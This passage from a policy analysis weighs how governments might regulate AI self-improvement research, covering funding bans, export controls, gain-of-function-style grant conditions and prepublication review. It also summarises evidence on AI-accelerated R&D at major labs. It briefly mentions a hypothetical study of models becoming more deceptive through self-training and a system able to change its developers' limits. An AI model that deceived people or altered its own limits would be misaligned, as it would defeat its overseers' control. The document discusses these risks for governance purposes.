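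| Defense Department and NSF bans | The agency's money and a partner on a list | Nearly all privately funded work; joint work with unlisted universities |
| OMB's proposed rule | Federal grant money and a partner that counts as a covered country or entity | Privately funded work; work with no foreign partner |
| US export controls | Transfer of controlled technology to another country or a foreign national | Work meant for publication; training methods that are on no control list |
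| US sanctions | A service to someone on the Treasury's list | Work by everyone else |
| China's draft export controls | Transfer abroad of technology above set thresholds | Published methods; most methods tried only on small models |

A few measures depend partly on the subject of the research. NSF's TRUST review can consider a project's subject, but it does not yet cover the agency's computer science directorate. Senator Hawley's bill targets AI specifically but does not distinguish self-improvement research from other AI work. China's draft comes closest to singling out self-improvement research, because an agent that runs machine-learning experiments could exceed its performance thresholds. But an agent that plans freight deliveries could exceed them too, since the thresholds measure how many steps an agent can complete, regardless of their purpose.

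The American funding bans also apply only when several conditions are met at once. Suppose that half of American university papers on self-improvement have federal funding, a tenth have a Chinese co-author, and a third of those co-authors work at listed institutions. These proportions are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. If they are independent, a list-based ban across all agencies would affect ½ × 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/60 of the papers, or less than 2 percent. OMB's rule would largely remove the last condition and affect up to 5 percent. Even if each proportion were twice as high, the list-based ban would not affect about 87 percent of the papers, or any of the research that companies do by themselves.

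### Where the work is done

Companies now do a great deal of self-improvement research and keep much of it private. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

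On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the difference, and Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 without it. These numbers are uncertain. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

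Nobody could have worked this out from published papers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even the speed-up itself is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

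OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models.

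Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts. By its count, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. AI can do this while people still limit the pace of the work, so the two statements need not conflict.

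The three companies disagree about how much AI speeds up their research, but each does and funds the work itself. Few universities could match the spending. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000. The Ohio professor's hypothetical $600,000 NSF grant would cover one researcher's AI use for 250 days at the median rate or 26 days at the top rate, with nothing left for salaries.

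There is much less evidence about Chinese laboratories. No Chinese developer appears to have opened its internal records to an outside evaluator as Anthropic did. R-Zero shows that Tencent's researchers work on self-training, and Absolute Zero shows the same of BIGAI, but published papers reveal little about a laboratory's unpublished work. The draft controls on the "core technology" of leading models suggest that Chinese officials think their companies have unpublished methods worth protecting. American grant conditions don't bind those companies.

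None of this shows what share of self-improvement research companies do, because no count can include unpublished work. University groups still produce ideas that companies can use, and they can test many of those ideas on small models. But grant conditions cannot reach most of the researchers who have the strongest models and the most computing power.

### The case that research security still helps

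Anthropic's redactions are good evidence for supporters of research security. The company knows its own work better than anyone, and it withheld details even from a public risk assessment because it thought they were too valuable to rivals. If details matter that much at Anthropic, they probably matter at a good university group too, and a close collaborator is most likely to learn them. Aghion and colleagues' study of Chinese researchers who lost American co-authors also supports this argument. A government therefore has a reason not to fund the transfer of such details to a university with a weapons laboratory, even if this would not stop all self-improvement research.

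The disclosure forms also give officials a central record of who works with whom. If a joint project at a university produced a method for training agents that turned out to be dangerous, the funding agency could look up the grant, find the disclosed partners and ask them who had the code. It could not do this for a privately funded project whose researchers had never applied for a grant.

Lists are also quick to extend. The Defense Department brought Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong under its bans with a single update, and it could add another university the same way if officials found that the university was passing self-improvement methods to the military. They would not have to define self-improvement research first, which is an advantage over any rule based on subject. But they would still need grounds for the listing, and strength in AI is not supposed to be one.

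### The case that it does not

If researchers intend to publish their joint work, research security can protect it only for a short time. For Absolute Zero, a ban would have protected a few months of early access and whatever the team never wrote down. A few months can matter in a field that moves this quickly, but nobody has shown how much.

Researchers can also switch to company or foundation funding, or to partners who are not on any list. A group in Shanghai that loses its American colleague can look for another collaborator in Toronto or Singapore.

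Commercial secrecy already protects the most advanced work in the way research security policy is meant to. Anthropic withheld its evidence from everyone, including Chinese laboratories, though no grant condition required it to. The rules on joint papers are strictest where researchers already planned to publish.

The case for research security policy is strongest when a partner has known military ties and the project involves knowledge that would help the military. The policy is a weak way to govern self-improvement research and does almost nothing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, because an entirely American team can build the same system without triggering any of the partner rules. It may even increase that risk if it stops researchers in the two countries from studying it together.

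### Joint research on AI safety

So far, the best-known joint work on AI safety has survived, mainly because governments don't pay for it. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that has met 12 times since October 2019. The participants have produced a glossary of AI terms in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the dialogue.

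Tsinghua takes part in the dialogue through its Center for International Security and Strategy, the only part of the university on the Defense Department's Section 1286 list. The most durable channel Li identifies therefore runs through a listed institution. The dialogue continued after the listing, and the partners updated the glossary seven months later, in January 2026. But the Defense Department could not fund joint research with the center without a waiver, and an American participant seeking defense money for other work would have reason to worry about the department's warning on such ties.

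Other meetings are in a similar position. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a US-based organization, went to Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI. Fudan was added to the Section 1286 list four months later. The forum also convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading scientists from both countries five times since October 2023. At the Beijing session in March 2024, Chinese and American scientists agreed on five nonbinding "red lines" for AI, one of which is that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

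Li also mentions the Singapore Consensus, a set of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, and two joint reports by the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. These are mostly statements and agendas, which foundations can easily afford because they require travel and meetings more than computer clusters.

Experiments are more exposed to the rules. Suppose the Ohio professor and a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong want to test whether models that write their own training problems become more deceptive over successive rounds. NSF's announced policy has no exception for safety research, so it would bar NSF funding for this project just as it would for one to make the models better at mathematics. The bills in Congress would allow waivers, but after the China Initiative, many researchers would probably drop the idea before asking for one.

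There appears to be no documented case of a funding ban ending a joint safety paper, and one would be hard to find because a project that never started leaves no paper. Existing papers such as R-Zero, which is useful for safety as well as for improving models, are better evidence of what is at stake.

A safety exception would be hard to write for the same reason. A better way to catch wrong answers in self-training would make the process both safer and more effective, so a Chinese partner who helped develop it would gain both benefits. Li also warns that many Chinese AI governance institutions are close to the state, and that an American co-author may not know whether a colleague is giving an independent view. Li, who has held research posts at institutes at Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, still wants Congress to ensure that research funding does not depend on avoiding Chinese partners.

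### Grant conditions based on content

A funder could regulate the research itself instead of the partners. The US government already does this in biology. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes disease-causing agents more harmful or more transmissible. A project meets the order's definition if it could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen to spread, making it resistant to treatment or recreating an extinct one. The definition applies regardless of who the researchers are, although the order separately ends funding for such work in countries of concern, including China.

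Almost immediately after the order, the NIH stopped accepting applications for this kind of research, effective May 7, and planned to suspend existing funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. A 12-page White House policy followed in 2026. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article from the Chinese magazine 科技导报, the policy covers all pathogens instead of a fixed list, requires researchers and universities to identify risky projects before they apply, and gives the final assessment to an independent board instead of the funding agency.

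An AI version might withhold federal money from research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks or achieves either of two outcomes:

- a system that trains its successor without a person approving each round
- a system that can change the limits its developers have placed on it

Absolute Zero arguably meets the first condition. But a small model getting better at coding and mathematics tests hardly counts as a serious consequence for society. The project's eligibility would therefore depend on how reviewers interpret the vaguest words in the rule.

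Biologists have had this problem too. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told 科技导报's source that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. AI would probably be harder still, because biologists start with an infectious agent or toxin, while a machine-learning group can start with any model and end up doing self-improvement research by automating one more step.

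Such a condition would bind anyone with a federal grant for AI, and probably their university. Under the biological order, a grantee's violation may count against the employer, and either may lose current funding immediately and eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years. Grantees must also agree in advance that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That would make it hard for them to defend against a False Claims Act case by arguing that the breach was immaterial, the kind of argument that defeated the last charge against Franklin Tao.

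Officials would learn of most breaches from applications, published papers or colleagues. A dangerous biology experiment needs a suitable laboratory and often DNA from a supplier, who can check the order. But a student can turn an ordinary AI experiment into a prohibited one in an afternoon by letting an agent edit its own training code, and people outside the group might not notice.

Of the three designs, only this one would directly address the fear of losing control, at least in universities, because it would stop a risky project even if every researcher were American. But it would not cover companies. The biological order has the same gap. It gave officials 180 days to prepare a strategy for research without federal funding and propose any legislation they needed. According to 科技导报, that part still depended on Congress in September 2026. A parallel policy on screening DNA orders also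 covers only federal grantees, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend it.

One provision of the biological order goes a little further by requiring institutions that receive federal money to report dangerous research even when someone else pays for it, as far as the law permits. Under an AI equivalent, the government could learn about the Ohio professor's company-funded project, but not about the company's work in its own laboratory. The government also buys software from AI companies and could put similar terms in those contracts. That would reach some of the relevant companies, though a company could decline the contract if it valued its research more.

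### Export controls on unpublished training methods

Export controls can bind companies that have never applied for a grant. The Commerce Department could add certain training methods to its control list and require a license to send them to China. China's draft rules would place similar limits on sending the core technology of its largest and leading models out of China.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold that China's draft uses. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

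That rule covered finished models, which are large files, but a method can be short enough to memorize. The central idea of R-Zero fits in one sentence, which an engineer could remember and use elsewhere without copying any files. The drafters of a control list would also have to describe methods they had not seen, because the methods that most need controlling are the ones companies have kept secret. A description broad enough to include them might also cover much of machine learning.

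The control would apply to a company's own staff as well as its foreign partners. Under the deemed-export rule, showing a controlled method to a Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco would require a license. This could affect many people, because nearly half of the Chinese researchers the Carnegie Endowment found still in the United States worked for companies. Some of them presumably have green cards or US citizenship and would be exempt. A company might apply for licenses for the others, move them to different projects or stop hiring people like them, and some would then take what they know to a competitor abroad.

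Breaches would be very hard to detect because researchers can share ideas in private conversation, which officials can't inspect as they would a shipment of chips. The government would have to rely on tips, companies' own reports and occasional investigations after a rival released something suspiciously similar. Even then, the rival might have had the same idea independently, which is common in this field.

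Two kinds of research would fall outside the rules. The fundamental research exclusion would still cover university work that researchers intend to publish, unless the Commerce Department narrowed the exclusion. A company could also use a controlled method as much as it liked inside the United States with American employees. Anthropic, for example, could double its pace of improvement again without a license, because it would not have exported anything.

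For anyone worried mainly about China, this is still the best targeted of the three designs, because it covers unpublished know-how at the companies that have the most of it. But it might add less than it seems to, because these companies already want to keep their methods from competitors, and trade secret law already punishes people who steal them. A license requirement would matter most when a company wanted to share a method with a Chinese partner and the government objected.

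### Review before publication

Neither of those designs would stop an American group that funds its own work from publishing a powerful method. To stop that, the government would have to read papers before publication and forbid some of them. American courts call this a prior restraint, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech makes it one of the hardest things for the government to justify.

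In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Since the government could not keep even a hydrogen bomb article out of print for long, it would have trouble blocking a paper on how models can write their own exercises.

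Computer code has some of the same protection. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before posting an encryption program's source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not a binding precedent. In 2000, though, another appeals court held in a similar case that the First Amendment protects source code.

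The government has more power to restrict publication when people have agreed to prepublication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing to the agency. The law is less clear for research funding. In 1991 a federal district court struck down a clause in an NIH contract that required Stanford University to get approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart device. Other courts need not follow that decision, but an agency that put a similar clause in AI grants could expect a lawsuit. Under such a clause, the project could also lose its fundamental research exclusion until the reviewers cleared the paper.

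A voluntary system would avoid most of these problems. Cryptographers tried one in the 1980s. Many sent their papers to the National Security Agency before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, which they were free to refuse. Something similar could work for self-improvement research, but only for the few papers whose authors are themselves worried.

Under a compulsory system, a breach would be easy to notice because the paper would be online, but by then readers everywhere could have downloaded it. The system also would not bind authors abroad. Absolute Zero's Beijing authors could have posted the paper themselves, and an American reviewer could not have stopped them. Review could also delay findings that make the research safer, such as R-Zero's account of how self-training fails.

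Companies that do not publish would have nothing to submit. Companies can also use private agreements to keep information from being published, which the First Amendment makes difficult for the government to do. For example, Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from METR's assessment before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
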